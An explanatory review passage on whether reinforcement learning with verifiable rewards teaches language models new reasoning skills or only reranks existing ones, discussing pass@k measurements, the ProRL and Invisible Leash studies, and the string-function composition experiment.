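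It is also hard to say what counts as sound reasoning. One of the paper's examples of correct reasoning is a solution to a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of a set of items. After two failed attempts, the base model sets up the right equation, but then writes 1924 for a sum that should be 2024 and 805 for one that should be 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts, and it gets the correct answer, 73. A teacher interested in the method might give the solution nearly full marks, a strict checker would reject it, and a benchmark that scores only answers would mark it correct.

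### Counting only sound reasoning

In June 2025, a group led by Microsoft Research Asia proposed a score that checks reasoning as well as answers (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*). The score is called CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning. It uses the ordinary pass@k formula but counts a sample as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. Suppose 10 of 1,024 samples for a problem have correct answers, but only one of those has sound reasoning. At k = 100, the ordinary score for that problem is about 64%, and the stricter one is about 10%.

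There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as a judge. It checked each solution three times. They report results under three rules, which accept a solution if it passed at least one check, at least two, or all three.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the pairs that Yue and colleagues had tested. On the ordinary curves, the base model again caught up with the trained model and in places overtook it. With the stricter count, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, whose answers the base model could not have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended.

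In one example, a question about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model reached the correct answer, 480, even though it assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the crossing point of its diagonals in the wrong place. Wen and colleagues also read cases in which the base model had a few right answers but the judge accepted none of the reasoning, and they agreed with the judge's objections.

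Other benchmarks showed much less improvement. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, an easier American competition, the base model could solve most problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement, perhaps because its training problems were all mathematical and had whole-number answers. Wen and colleagues also compared a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with a version trained further on mathematics, and no clear gap remained on AIME at large k. Their evidence that training extended mathematical ability therefore comes from one pair of models on two sets of 30 problems.

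The judge is the weak point, as they acknowledge. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by luck ten times in 1,024 attempts, and each of the judge's three readings wrongly passes a flawed solution 10% of the time. If the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten flawed solutions passes is 96% under the "any" rule, 25% under the "most" rule and 1% under the "all" rule. But a strict rule may also reject the only sound solution a base model found, while a trained model with dozens of sound solutions can lose a few and still get credit for the problem. The three readings are also unlikely to be independent, because the same model does all of them and will tend to repeat its mistakes.

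Style could also affect the scores, because the judge's instructions listed missing steps and incomplete justification among the errors to look for. A trained model that writes out its steps more fully would score higher even if its method were the same. Wen and colleagues mention a related explanation for their results, that the model learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors.

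They also offer a theorem about why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let c be the chance that a sample's reasoning is sound, α the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, and β the chance after unsound reasoning. The average reward is cα + (1 − c)β. With large groups, GRPO then gives samples these average advantages:

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

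where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With c = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. As long as sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, training pushes towards it, even though the verifier never reads a line of it.

The theorem is compatible with reranking, though. It describes how training makes sound reasoning more common when some samples already contain it. If c is zero, training has no sound solution to reinforce, and the theorem doesn't show how one could arise, so the case for new ability has to rest on the measurements.

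Later work disputes how far the improvement in reasoning extends. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that training on right answers does not generally make a model's written reasoning matter more to its answer, or the answer easier to check from that reasoning. On a matrix-manipulation task, a model could raise its accuracy through shortcuts while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Such a shortcut breaks the theorem's assumption that sound reasoning has the advantage. These findings don't refute the AIME comparison, which measured something different, but they are evidence against a general rule that rewarding right answers produces good reasoning.

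Programming benchmarks don't need a judge, and the two groups got different results on them. Yue and colleagues saw crossings with the coding models they tested. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its distilled starting model on six versions of LiveCodeBench, and on most of them the trained model kept a clear lead up to 1,024 samples. Skywork-OR1-7B, another trained model, also stayed ahead on the latest version. Luck can't easily explain either set of results. More likely, only some training runs extend the range of problems a model can solve in practice.

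To reduce the effect of luck, Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a success probability of at least τ. On a set of probability problems that differed from the training problems, the base model led at large k and also did well at thresholds below 1%, but its score dropped sharply at 2.5%. A threshold like this removes most lucky hits, but it also removes rare sound solutions. A model that had only been reranked would also win by this measure, because reranking raises low success probabilities. Cover@τ is useful for choosing a model, but it can't show whether a skill is new.

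*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits guessing more simply, by stopping at 32 samples. However, a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has a 15% chance of solving it within that limit. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out multiple-choice tests, where a few guesses cover every option. Its trained model stayed above Qwen3-8B-Base up to 128 samples on four mathematics benchmarks, including both years of AIME, but the curves crossed at four samples on a test of general reasoning. The curves therefore need not cross, even on the kind of benchmark that produced the original result.

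### What an easy benchmark can show

A September 2026 check by Du, Tang and colleagues, in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, gives unusually clear evidence of reranking. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards, and sampled the base model 64 times on each.

| Samples (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
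| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29. It had originally failed them under greedy decoding, in which a model always takes the most likely next token and so gives only one answer. A model can fail a problem this way even if it solves it fairly often when sampling, and the base model's average success probability on these problems was 23.5%. Training made the model reliable on problems it could already solve.

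But the way the researchers chose the problems almost guaranteed this result. They took problems that the base model got wrong once, on a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, so few were likely to be beyond it. Even ignoring how the problems were chosen, 29 out of 29 is compatible with a true share of about 90%, because a sample of 29 would then contain no exceptions about 5% of the time. The result is very little evidence about olympiad problems that the base model fails hundreds of times in a row.

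Some of the gain on such problems comes from learning the answer format. In a short training run by Du and colleagues with a different small model, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when a correct answer also had to carry the required tag, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when the tag didn't matter. The share of answers with a valid tag rose from 9% to 53%. This is a real example of the bottleneck described earlier. The strict score is roughly the chance of a right answer multiplied by the chance of a valid tag, and training mostly improved the chance of a valid tag. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy without the tag requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the mathematics.

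They also tried giving the base model a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training. On GSM8K, this raised its accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. Prompting therefore achieved about 97% of the gain from training on the easier benchmark but only 36% on the harder one. The rest of the gain may still be reranking, since there are other ways to draw out an ability the base model already has, but a reader who saw only the GSM8K results would think training had added far less than one who saw only the MATH-500 results.

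An easy benchmark is good for showing that training makes a model more reliable. It can also reveal losses, because the base model already solves many problems that the trained model might fail. But like MATH-500, it leaves few problems for the trained model to newly solve. When Wen and colleagues split the LiveCodeBench results for Skywork-OR1 by difficulty, the two models differed at large k only on the medium and hard problems. Both scored close to perfect on the easy ones.

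The choice of training problems limits the result in the same way. The SimpleRL models trained on GSM8K and MATH, where the base models could already solve most problems given enough attempts, so they had little need to learn a new method. Omni-MATH was harder, but the models made only eight attempts per problem at each step, so a problem that the base model had failed 256 times would rarely have produced a success to learn from. The crossing curves are good evidence about what these training runs did, but testing whether reinforcement learning can teach a skill requires problems that need a new skill and a way to reward the first successes. This is why Yuan and colleagues replied with artificial problems whose difficulty they could set.

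## ProRL and the Invisible Leash: results by task and by problems gained and lost

If short training on familiar mathematics mostly reranks, an obvious next step is to train for longer and on more kinds of problem. Researchers at NVIDIA did this in *ProRL: Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models* (Liu and colleagues, May 2025). *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the paper as claiming that prolonged training can reach new regions of the solution space.

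Two months later, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the same model and found that it had lost more problems than it had gained. The two papers share four authors. ProRL argues from results for separate tasks, while *The Invisible Leash?* argues from counts of individual problems. Both kinds of results show changes that an overall average would hide.

### A longer and more varied training run

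ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned through distillation to write long reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a separate report on the trained model, describes about 136,000 training problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 programming tasks and 10,000 exercises in following instructions. The puzzles covered 96 kinds of task and came from Reasoning Gym, a set of programs that generate problems and check the answers.

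Training took about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on the team's 32 GPUs. Scores on programming contests dropped sharply when the team extended the first run, and in a later run the model began repeating its answers without stopping. The team used a version of GRPO with a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Whenever progress stalled, they replaced the reference with a recent snapshot and restarted from there, for eight runs in all.

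Attempts at programming tasks and puzzles could earn partial credit, such as the share of tests a program passed. Because failed programs could score differently from one another, even a group with no fully correct attempt could give a training signal.

With one attempt per problem, scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on the puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came only from correct formatting. The base model kept putting its answers in a box, as is usual in mathematics, when the instructions asked for answer tags, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. A low starting score didn't guarantee a large gain. On several harder groups of puzzles, including code, cognition and games, the trained model often made no real progress, which *Scaling Up RL* attributes to missing skills or background knowledge.

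### Results on separate puzzles

Wu and colleagues made the comparison fairer to the base model by clarifying the instructions and accepting more answer formats. They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question on 15 Reasoning Gym tasks, focusing on those the ProRL paper had described as hard for the base model. The table gives the percentage of questions solved on eight of the tasks.

| Task | Base, 1 sample | ProRL, 1 sample | Most samples drawn | Base, most samples | ProRL, most samples |
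|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet | 2.4 | 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
| ARC 1D | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2,048 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0.0 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12.0 | 96.0 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Dice | 0.0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Leg counting | 4.0 | 28.0 | 1,024 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Family relationships | 14.0 | 84.0 | 1,024 | 100 | 88.0 |
| Power function | 46.5 | 62.4 | 1,024 | 100 | 90.1 |

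In BoxNet, a model must plan how to move boxes around a grid, and in ARC 1D it must find the rule that turns one row of digits into another. Both models reached 100% on the other seven tasks.

Averaging the 15 tasks would hide most of this. ProRL's average lead is 43 points at one sample, 8 points at 1,024, and 0.2 points at the largest number of samples drawn for each task. The 0.2-point average includes three tasks on which ProRL leads by 10 to 15 points and three on which it trails by 10 to 12, but the averages alone look like pure reranking.

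The base model solved at least some problems in each of the 15 tasks. It solved no dice questions within four samples, but all of them within 8,192. On the 20-vertex graphs, ProRL's lead shrank from 88 points at one sample to 10 at 4,096, so the base model might have caught up with more samples. On ARC 1D, the lead peaked at 30 points around 32 samples and then fell to 11.

BoxNet provides the best evidence of a lasting gain. The trained model's lead there grew from 7 points to about 15 at 2,048 samples and was still about 15 at 16,384. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. It solved 34% of BoxNet questions within 1,024 samples before training and 51% afterwards. They trained it for only 200 steps, and only on mathematics, so a gain on BoxNet evidently doesn't require a very long run or practice on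 puzzles.

Cheng and colleagues say that large gains generally appear where the base model initially solves few problems, and that this broadly agrees with ProRL. The puzzles fit this pattern only loosely. The base model started at 2.4% or less on all three tasks with a lasting gain. But it also started at zero on dice, where it caught up with the trained model, and at 4% on leg counting, which ended in a loss.

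On the three tasks where ProRL fell behind, drawing more samples barely helped it. It solved 30% of the leg-counting questions with both two samples and 1,024. On the power function, it reached 90.1% at eight samples and stayed there. Presumably it gives much the same wrong answer every time to the questions it fails. In mathematics, too, Wu and colleagues found that the entropy of ProRL's final answers, a measure of how varied they are, was half that of the base model.

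Luck probably explains some of the base model's advantage on these tasks. The answer to a family question is a single word such as "aunt", and a leg count is a whole number, so a model that varies its answers will get some of them right by accident in 1,024 attempts. It is much harder to colour a 20-vertex graph or plan BoxNet moves by accident. If answers counted only when the reasoning was sound, the losses on family relationships and leg counting might shrink, while the gains on BoxNet and the graphs would probably shrink less. The loss on the power function is harder to explain by luck.

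### Counting the problems gained and lost

For their main count, Wu and colleagues gave both models the same number of attempts at each question and sorted the questions into four categories:

- preservation: both models solved it at least once
- expansion: only the trained model solved it
- shrinkage: only the base model solved it
- out of support: neither model solved it

Expansion and shrinkage are the entries and exits defined earlier. The categories apply to questions, not individual solutions, so a question counts as preserved even if the trained model has lost all but one method of solving it.

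Models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters got 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 2,048 at each other question. The 14-billion-parameter models got half as many. A model that fails all 8,192 attempts could still have a success probability of up to about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

The table gives problems gained / lost for five trained models. The ProRL column is the first released version of ProRL's model.

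| Benchmark | **ProRL 1.5B** | AceReason 7B | Skywork-OR1 7B | AceReason 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | **0 / 3** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2025 | **2 / 4** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| AMC 2023 | **0 / 0** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MATH-500 | **0 / 1** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Minerva | **0 / 22** | 1 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 8 | 3 / 5 |
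| OlympiadBench | **3 / 26** | 4 / 6 | 0 / 31 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 6 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | **3 / 26** | 10 / 23 | 13 / 20 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 5 |
| LiveBench, reasoning | **0 / 6** | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LiveBench, coding | **5 / 13** | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| LiveBench, language | **2 / 3** | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| SciBench (science) | **10 / 35** | 4 / 12 | 4 / 17 | 2 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
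| LiveCodeBench v5 | **10 / 21** | 5 / 6 | 5 / 7 | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | **1 / 3** | 1 / 2 | 2 / 4 | – | – |
| Total | **36 / 163** | 28 / 56 | 26 / 86 | 8 / 23 | 16 / 23 |

Losses equal or exceed gains in every cell. ProRL's second version gained 48 problems and lost 175, each 12 more than the first version, so the net loss stayed at 127. OLMo-2 1B (83 gained, 104 lost, with 256 attempts) and a vision-language model (3 gained, 4 lost) also lost more problems than they gained. The differences for these two models and Phi-4 are small enough to be sampling noise, but ProRL's is not.

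Some of these benchmarks left very little room for improvement. ProRL's base model had already solved 1,411 of the 1,547 mathematics questions, which left 136. ProRL gained 5 of those 136 (3.7%) and lost 56 of the 1,411 (4.0%), so the two rates are close even though the counts differ elevenfold. On the other subjects, it gained 4.4% of the questions the base model had not solved and lost 9.3% of those it had.

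The other models in the table gained problems at a higher rate than they lost them. AceReason 7B, for example, gained 4.4% of the problems its base model had failed and lost 2.0% of those it had solved. But comparing rates makes training look better than it is. Two identical models would gain and lose equal numbers of problems by chance, and the gains would still have the higher rate because they are divided by the smaller group, the problems the base model failed. The counts are the right measure of whether a model can solve more problems overall, and ProRL clearly lost more problems than it gained on these benchmarks.

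These totals exclude the Reasoning Gym puzzles. Gains must outnumber losses on BoxNet, ARC 1D and the 20-vertex graphs, because the trained model solved more questions there at the largest number of samples. Adding all 15 puzzle tasks would hardly have changed the balance, since their gains and losses nearly cancel, but adding only those three would have made the result much more favourable to ProRL.

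Wu and colleagues found two other exceptions when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and gave it 256 attempts per problem. The trained model solved one more problem than its base model on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025, but fewer on the other four mathematics benchmarks.

They also trained the same base model on written solutions to problems from the same collection. On OlympiadBench, this gained 49 problems and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. So the base model could learn to solve more of these problems, and the benchmark had enough unsolved problems left to measure a gain.

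### How both papers can be right

ProRL claims that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model solves. The Invisible Leash reports that, on a particular set of benchmarks, it lost more problems than it gained. Both can be true of the same model, and they appear to be true of ProRL's. According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL also argued that the crossing pattern is specific to domains in which the base model is already well trained. MATH-500, OlympiadBench and SciBench make up 55% of the questions in the Invisible Leash's count for ProRL, and the base model had solved over 92% of each.

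The choice of tasks therefore explains a good deal, but not why training helps on one task and hurts on another. Cheng and colleagues propose that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that training changes which strategies it picks. In their idealised version, training keeps only the strategies that work best across related training problems, in their original proportions.

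Suppose only one strategy works on a new problem, and the base model picks it once in 1,000 attempts. Suppose also that the strategies favoured by training together account for 5% of the base model's attempts at this problem. If the working strategy is among them, training raises its probability to 0.001 / 0.05 = 2%. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts then rises from 23% to 99%, assuming the model always carries out the strategy correctly. If the working strategy is not among them, both probabilities fall to zero. A problem the base model rarely solves can therefore become either an entry or an exit, depending on what was in the training set.

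Some of their results fit this. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone moved its pass@1024 on a set of programming contests in the opposite direction from training it on mathematics plus programming. They also compared the strategies that the base and trained models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used binary search, a much faster method.

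However, sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new. A strategy that the base model uses in 10% of its answers would be missing from all 16 about 19% of the time. In the theory, training also never adds a strategy but only makes rare ones common, which is still reranking by the strictest definition.

Yao and colleagues instead explain the conflict by the length of training. They argue that training first reinforces correct steps that the model already samples often, while better but rarer steps stay rare. Once the common steps are almost certain, their probability can barely rise, and an occasional success with a rarer step can shift probability towards it. The range of problems the model can solve would therefore shrink at first and might expand later.

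The checkpoints in the Invisible Leash show the opposite order. Wu and colleagues followed ProRL's base model through 300 steps of DAPO training, with 256 attempts per problem. On OlympiadBench, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, but had gained only 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, a small net gain appeared partway through and then vanished. The second stage may need more than 300 steps to begin, but longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough, since ProRL trained for far longer and still ended with a net loss on the same benchmarks.

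Part of ProRL's improvement with one attempt may come from finishing more answers within the length limit rather than from finding new solutions. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models, including ProRL's second version, with their starting models under fixed limits on answer length. Yang split each gain into three parts: finishing before the limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus any problems lost in the same way. On physics problems, at the limit of about 8,000 tokens used in ProRL's training, its whole gain came from finishing more answers before the limit.

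None of the 20 models gained more than 2.1 points from newly solved problems on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as newly solved after Yang drew more samples or read the solutions. The BoxNet gain looks unusual beside these results, but they don't contradict it, since it concerns a different kind of task and a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

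### Newer counts, and which problems disappear

Gains and losses are much closer to even in *Flat-RLVR* (October 2026). Kim, Lee and Yoon trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with ordinary GRPO on the MATH training set and gave it 256 attempts at each problem in MATH-500, AMC 2023 and three years of AIME. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the trained model gained 5.4% of the problems and lost 6.3%. The base and trained models both solved 57.7%, and neither solved 30.6%.

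The net loss of 0.9 points is fragile. The benchmarks are weighted equally and each AIME has only 30 problems, so one AIME problem changes the average by 0.67 points. The percentages imply a base score of 64.0% and a GRPO score of 63.1%, but over three training runs GRPO averaged 64.8%, slightly above the base model. The gains and losses are several times larger than the net change.

The paper's own method, Flat-GRPO, lost only 2.8% and gained 6.3%, so the losses under ordinary GRPO are not simply a necessary result of its gains. At regular intervals, Flat-GRPO shifts the model's parameters in the direction that worsens the training objective, then calculates the update from there. This favours parameter values that still work when they change a little. Flat-GRPO still had losses on a set of basic programming problems, where the base model solved 91.5% within 256 attempts, GRPO 85.6% and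 Flat-GRPO 89.6%.

Zhou's July 2026 measurements agree with the earlier prediction that losses concentrate on boundary problems, which the base model rarely solves. In three training runs on Omni-MATH, GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% and lowered pass@256 only from 69.1% to 68.3%. But in a separate breakdown of 3,000 problems, pass@256 on the boundary problems fell by 39 points.

The exact counts are hard to trust. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems of all kinds, which is impossible if both numbers cover the same set, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The direction of the result is more believable because it was the same in all three runs and because a change aimed at these problems helped. If the base model failed a training problem in all eight trial attempts, the modified method stopped rewarding answers to it and only penalised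 the model for moving away from the base model's behaviour on it. Reported boundary losses fell from 654 to 91, and pass@256 on Omni-MATH rose to 73.0%, about 4 points above the base model, even though the method was designed only to protect rare correct answers.

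## String functions: the experiment that named the reranking illusion

Nobody knows exactly what the base models tested on the mathematics benchmarks had learned in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether they gained any new skills from reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a task. They gave 25 simple string operations meaningless names, taught a model each operation separately, and then tested whether it could learn to chain them through reinforcement learning.

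Yuan and colleagues first presented the work in a blog post, where they wrote only that the pass@k argument for reranking "may be flawed". In their September 2025 paper, they called the flaw the reranking illusion. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

### The task and the two stages of training

In each problem, the model sees a short program that applies one or more functions to a string, and must predict the output without writing code. The functions might remove vowels, rotate the letters or shift each letter along the alphabet. They have names such as func_16, so the model can't guess from the name what each one does. The difficulty level is the nesting depth. A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies a second function to the result of the first, and so on.

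One of the paper's Level 3 examples asks for

func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))

The innermost function comes first. Func_2 removes vowels, which leaves "htk". Func_14 doubles every letter, which gives "hhttkk". Func_10 makes the letters alternate between lower and upper case, so the answer is "hHtTkK". None of the steps is hard, but the model has to recall what three arbitrary names mean, apply the functions in the right order and pass each result correctly to the next step.

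In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, answered 50,000 single-function problems ten times each, with the function's definition in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues dropped the problems it always got right and kept the correct answers to the others. They then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 116,000 remaining examples. To reproduce the answers, the model had to memorise what each function's name meant. This fine-tuned model is the base model in the string experiments.

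The second stage hides the definitions throughout. Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two groups, trained the model on problems from one group and tested it on problems from the other, so it had to chain functions it knew individually but had never chained during reinforcement learning. They compared three training sets of 50,000 problems each, one with only Level 1 problems, one with only Level 2, and one with half of each. They used the DAPO recipe, with 16 answers per problem. The test set had 256 problems at each level from 1 to 8.

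The held-out functions are a little less new than they seem. The published code contains three pairs in which both functions always give the same output: two functions repeat a string, two rotate it and two interlace it with another. The 25 function names therefore cover only 22 different behaviours. If the split separated a pair, the model practised chaining one function in training and was tested on its duplicate. That would help only if the model treated the two names as equivalent, so the overlap probably doesn't explain much of the result.

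### Results by level

The table gives accuracy on held-out problems with one attempt each, in percent.

| Second-stage training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, Level 1 only | about 90 | under 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, with Level 2 problems | – | 64 | about 30 | about 15 |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples, Level 2 only | – | 15 | at most 2.6 | – |

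Training on single functions made the model very good at them but hardly any better at chaining them. Adding two-function problems to the training made it much better at those, and also at problems with three and four functions, which it had never been trained on. It also improved somewhat at Level 5.

Yuan and colleagues give the starting point at Level 3 as 5% in one place and "near-zero" in another. The lower figure is probably closer, because the fine-tuned model in the last row began from the same base and never got above 2.6%.

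Accuracy also falls faster with depth than independent errors would predict. If the trained model only made independent mistakes on single functions, 64% at Level 2 would mean 80% accuracy per function, which would give 51% at Level 3 and 41% at Level 4. The actual results are well below that, probably in part because some functions make the string much longer. Putting brackets round each of ten letters produces 50 characters, and adding the mirror image makes 100, so the model has more text to process correctly at each later step. The deeper levels therefore test accuracy on long strings as well as the ability to compose functions.

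### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

The last row of the table shows whether practice on two-function problems is enough without reinforcement learning. In rejection fine-tuning, the model answers the training problems, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model learns to predict the text of the right ones. Yuan and colleagues repeated this for several rounds, each time with new answers from the latest model.

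Accuracy was only 15% even on Level 2 problems like those in the training set, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is key, as well as the right training problems.

The two methods differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Reinforcement learning updates the model after every small batch and then samples again, while rejection fine-tuning samples a whole dataset before each round. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which rejection fine-tuning never uses.

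The wrong answers may be especially useful here, because a model can sometimes skip a function and still be right. One of the 25 functions reverses the order of words, which does nothing to a single word, and another removes characters that aren't letters. If an outer function leaves the string unchanged, a model that ignores it still gets the correct answer, and rejection fine-tuning would train the model to ignore functions. Reinforcement learning would also reward this shortcut on those problems, but would penalise it on the many others where it fails. Yuan and colleagues don't propose this mechanism, but it fits the errors they found.

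### How the errors changed

Yuan and colleagues had Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro sort answers to Level 3 problems into five types. An answer could be correct, ignore the composition, stop partway through, misread how the functions fit together, or handle the structure correctly but get a single function wrong.

The base model, the model trained only on Level 1 and the rejection fine-tuned model failed in similar ways. More than half of each model's failures ignored the composition, and more than 35% misread it. After reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems, 28.1% of answers were correct and none ignored the composition. The most common failure, at 55%, was getting a single function wrong.

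If that 55% is a share of all answers, the trained model handled the structure correctly about 83% of the time and got every function right in about a third of those cases, which works out to roughly 70% accuracy per function. As in the earlier discussion of problems that need two skills, training had largely removed one bottleneck and exposed the other. A score for correct answers alone would show that the model still fails 72% of Level 3 problems, but not that it now fails for a different reason.

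The answers to the "htoek" problem show the change. The base model applied only one function, alternating the case of the original letters, and answered "hToEk". The model trained on single functions removed the vowels and alternated the case but did not double the letters, so it answered "hTk". The model trained on Level 2 problems first doubled every letter of the original word and got a ten-letter result. It then redid the chain, removing the vowels first, and reached the right answer.

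### Transfer to Countdown

A more surprising result comes from a different task, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. A problem's level is how many numbers the player is given, and the easiest problems have two.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a new base model on the basic skills for both string problems and Countdown, then trained it with reinforcement learning on string problems only. The base model averaged about 17% on three-number Countdown problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised the average to about 20%, while training on a mix of single functions and chains of two raised it to 35%. On four-number problems, the model trained on the mix reached about 6%, and the others were close to zero.

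The small gain from practising single functions suggests that the improvement wasn't just a general benefit of reinforcement learning, such as tidier answers. Chaining wasn't enough by itself, since a model that had learned to chain string functions but had never trained on Countdown failed completely.

Still, reranking could also produce a rise from 17% to 35% in average accuracy. The base model already solved some three-number problems, and the Countdown results are averages over 32 answers per problem, not pass@k curves. They show that practice on one task helped on another, but not that the model gained solutions it previously lacked. The four-number result is more suggestive of new solutions because the starting score was so low.

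Yuan and colleagues also narrowed their claim slightly in the conference version. In the September 2025 abstract, they wrote that the model "has never trained on any compositional problems in the target task". In the ICLR abstract, they say that it never trained *with RL* on such problems, so the fine-tuning could have included some composition.

### The pass@k curves

The paper's central figure compares the base model with two trained models at every level, for up to 1,024 samples per problem. On Levels 1 and 2, the lead of the model trained on both levels shrinks as the number of samples grows, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. From Level 3 upwards, the lead grows with more samples. At Level 5, it increases from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with 1,024.

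A 25-point gain on 256 problems means 64 more problems solved. Since the change in solved problems equals entries minus exits, the trained model must have solved at least 64 Level 5 problems that the base model failed in all 1,024 attempts. That is far more entries than a 30-problem AIME test could have. Lucky guesses can't explain them, because the model has to produce an exact string, often a long one.

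The model trained only on single functions stayed close to the base model at almost every level, so reinforcement learning alone didn't produce the widening gap.

Even a single difficulty level included both problems the base model could solve now and then and problems it almost never solved. The base model's scores on Level 3 were small, but with a 3% chance of solving each problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts, and the trained model's lead would have vanished. The lead grew instead, so the base model's successes must have come mostly from a minority of the problems, perhaps including some on which it could safely skip a function.

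With a practical limit of about 1,000 samples, the difference at Level 5 is large. But as the peak formula showed earlier, a widening gap doesn't prove that the base model had no chance of solving the harder problems.

### Two explanations for earlier results

Yuan and colleagues offer two reasons why earlier studies found only reranking. A model may have learned a new skill that was hard to see in an average over problems that need different skills. Or the model may not have learned the skill, because the training problems never rewarded it. Only the first case is an illusion. In the second, people who concluded that training had only reranked were right about that model.

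The string experiment strongly supports the explanation about training. Two models started from the same base and trained with the same algorithm, but only the one that practised two-function problems learned to chain functions. The model trained on single functions had hardly any chaining skill for a breakdown by level to reveal.

This also seems the better explanation for much of the mathematics evidence from early 2025. For instance, the AIME average reported by Yue and colleagues did not hide any newly solved problems. Yuan and colleagues lean towards the same view in their paper's conclusions. They blame training and testing on problems that base models can already solve, which give a model little incentive to learn anything new.

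*OMEGA* (2025), a study of whether models can combine mathematical skills, fits this too. Its models practised two skills separately and often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that no training problem rewarded combining the skills. Their own run on single functions had a similar result, although a later experiment with algebra puzzles conflicted with this.

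### Pooling the levels

The paper reports each level separately, without averaging them, so it doesn't show the illusion happening. A rough calculation from the published results gives an idea of when it would occur.

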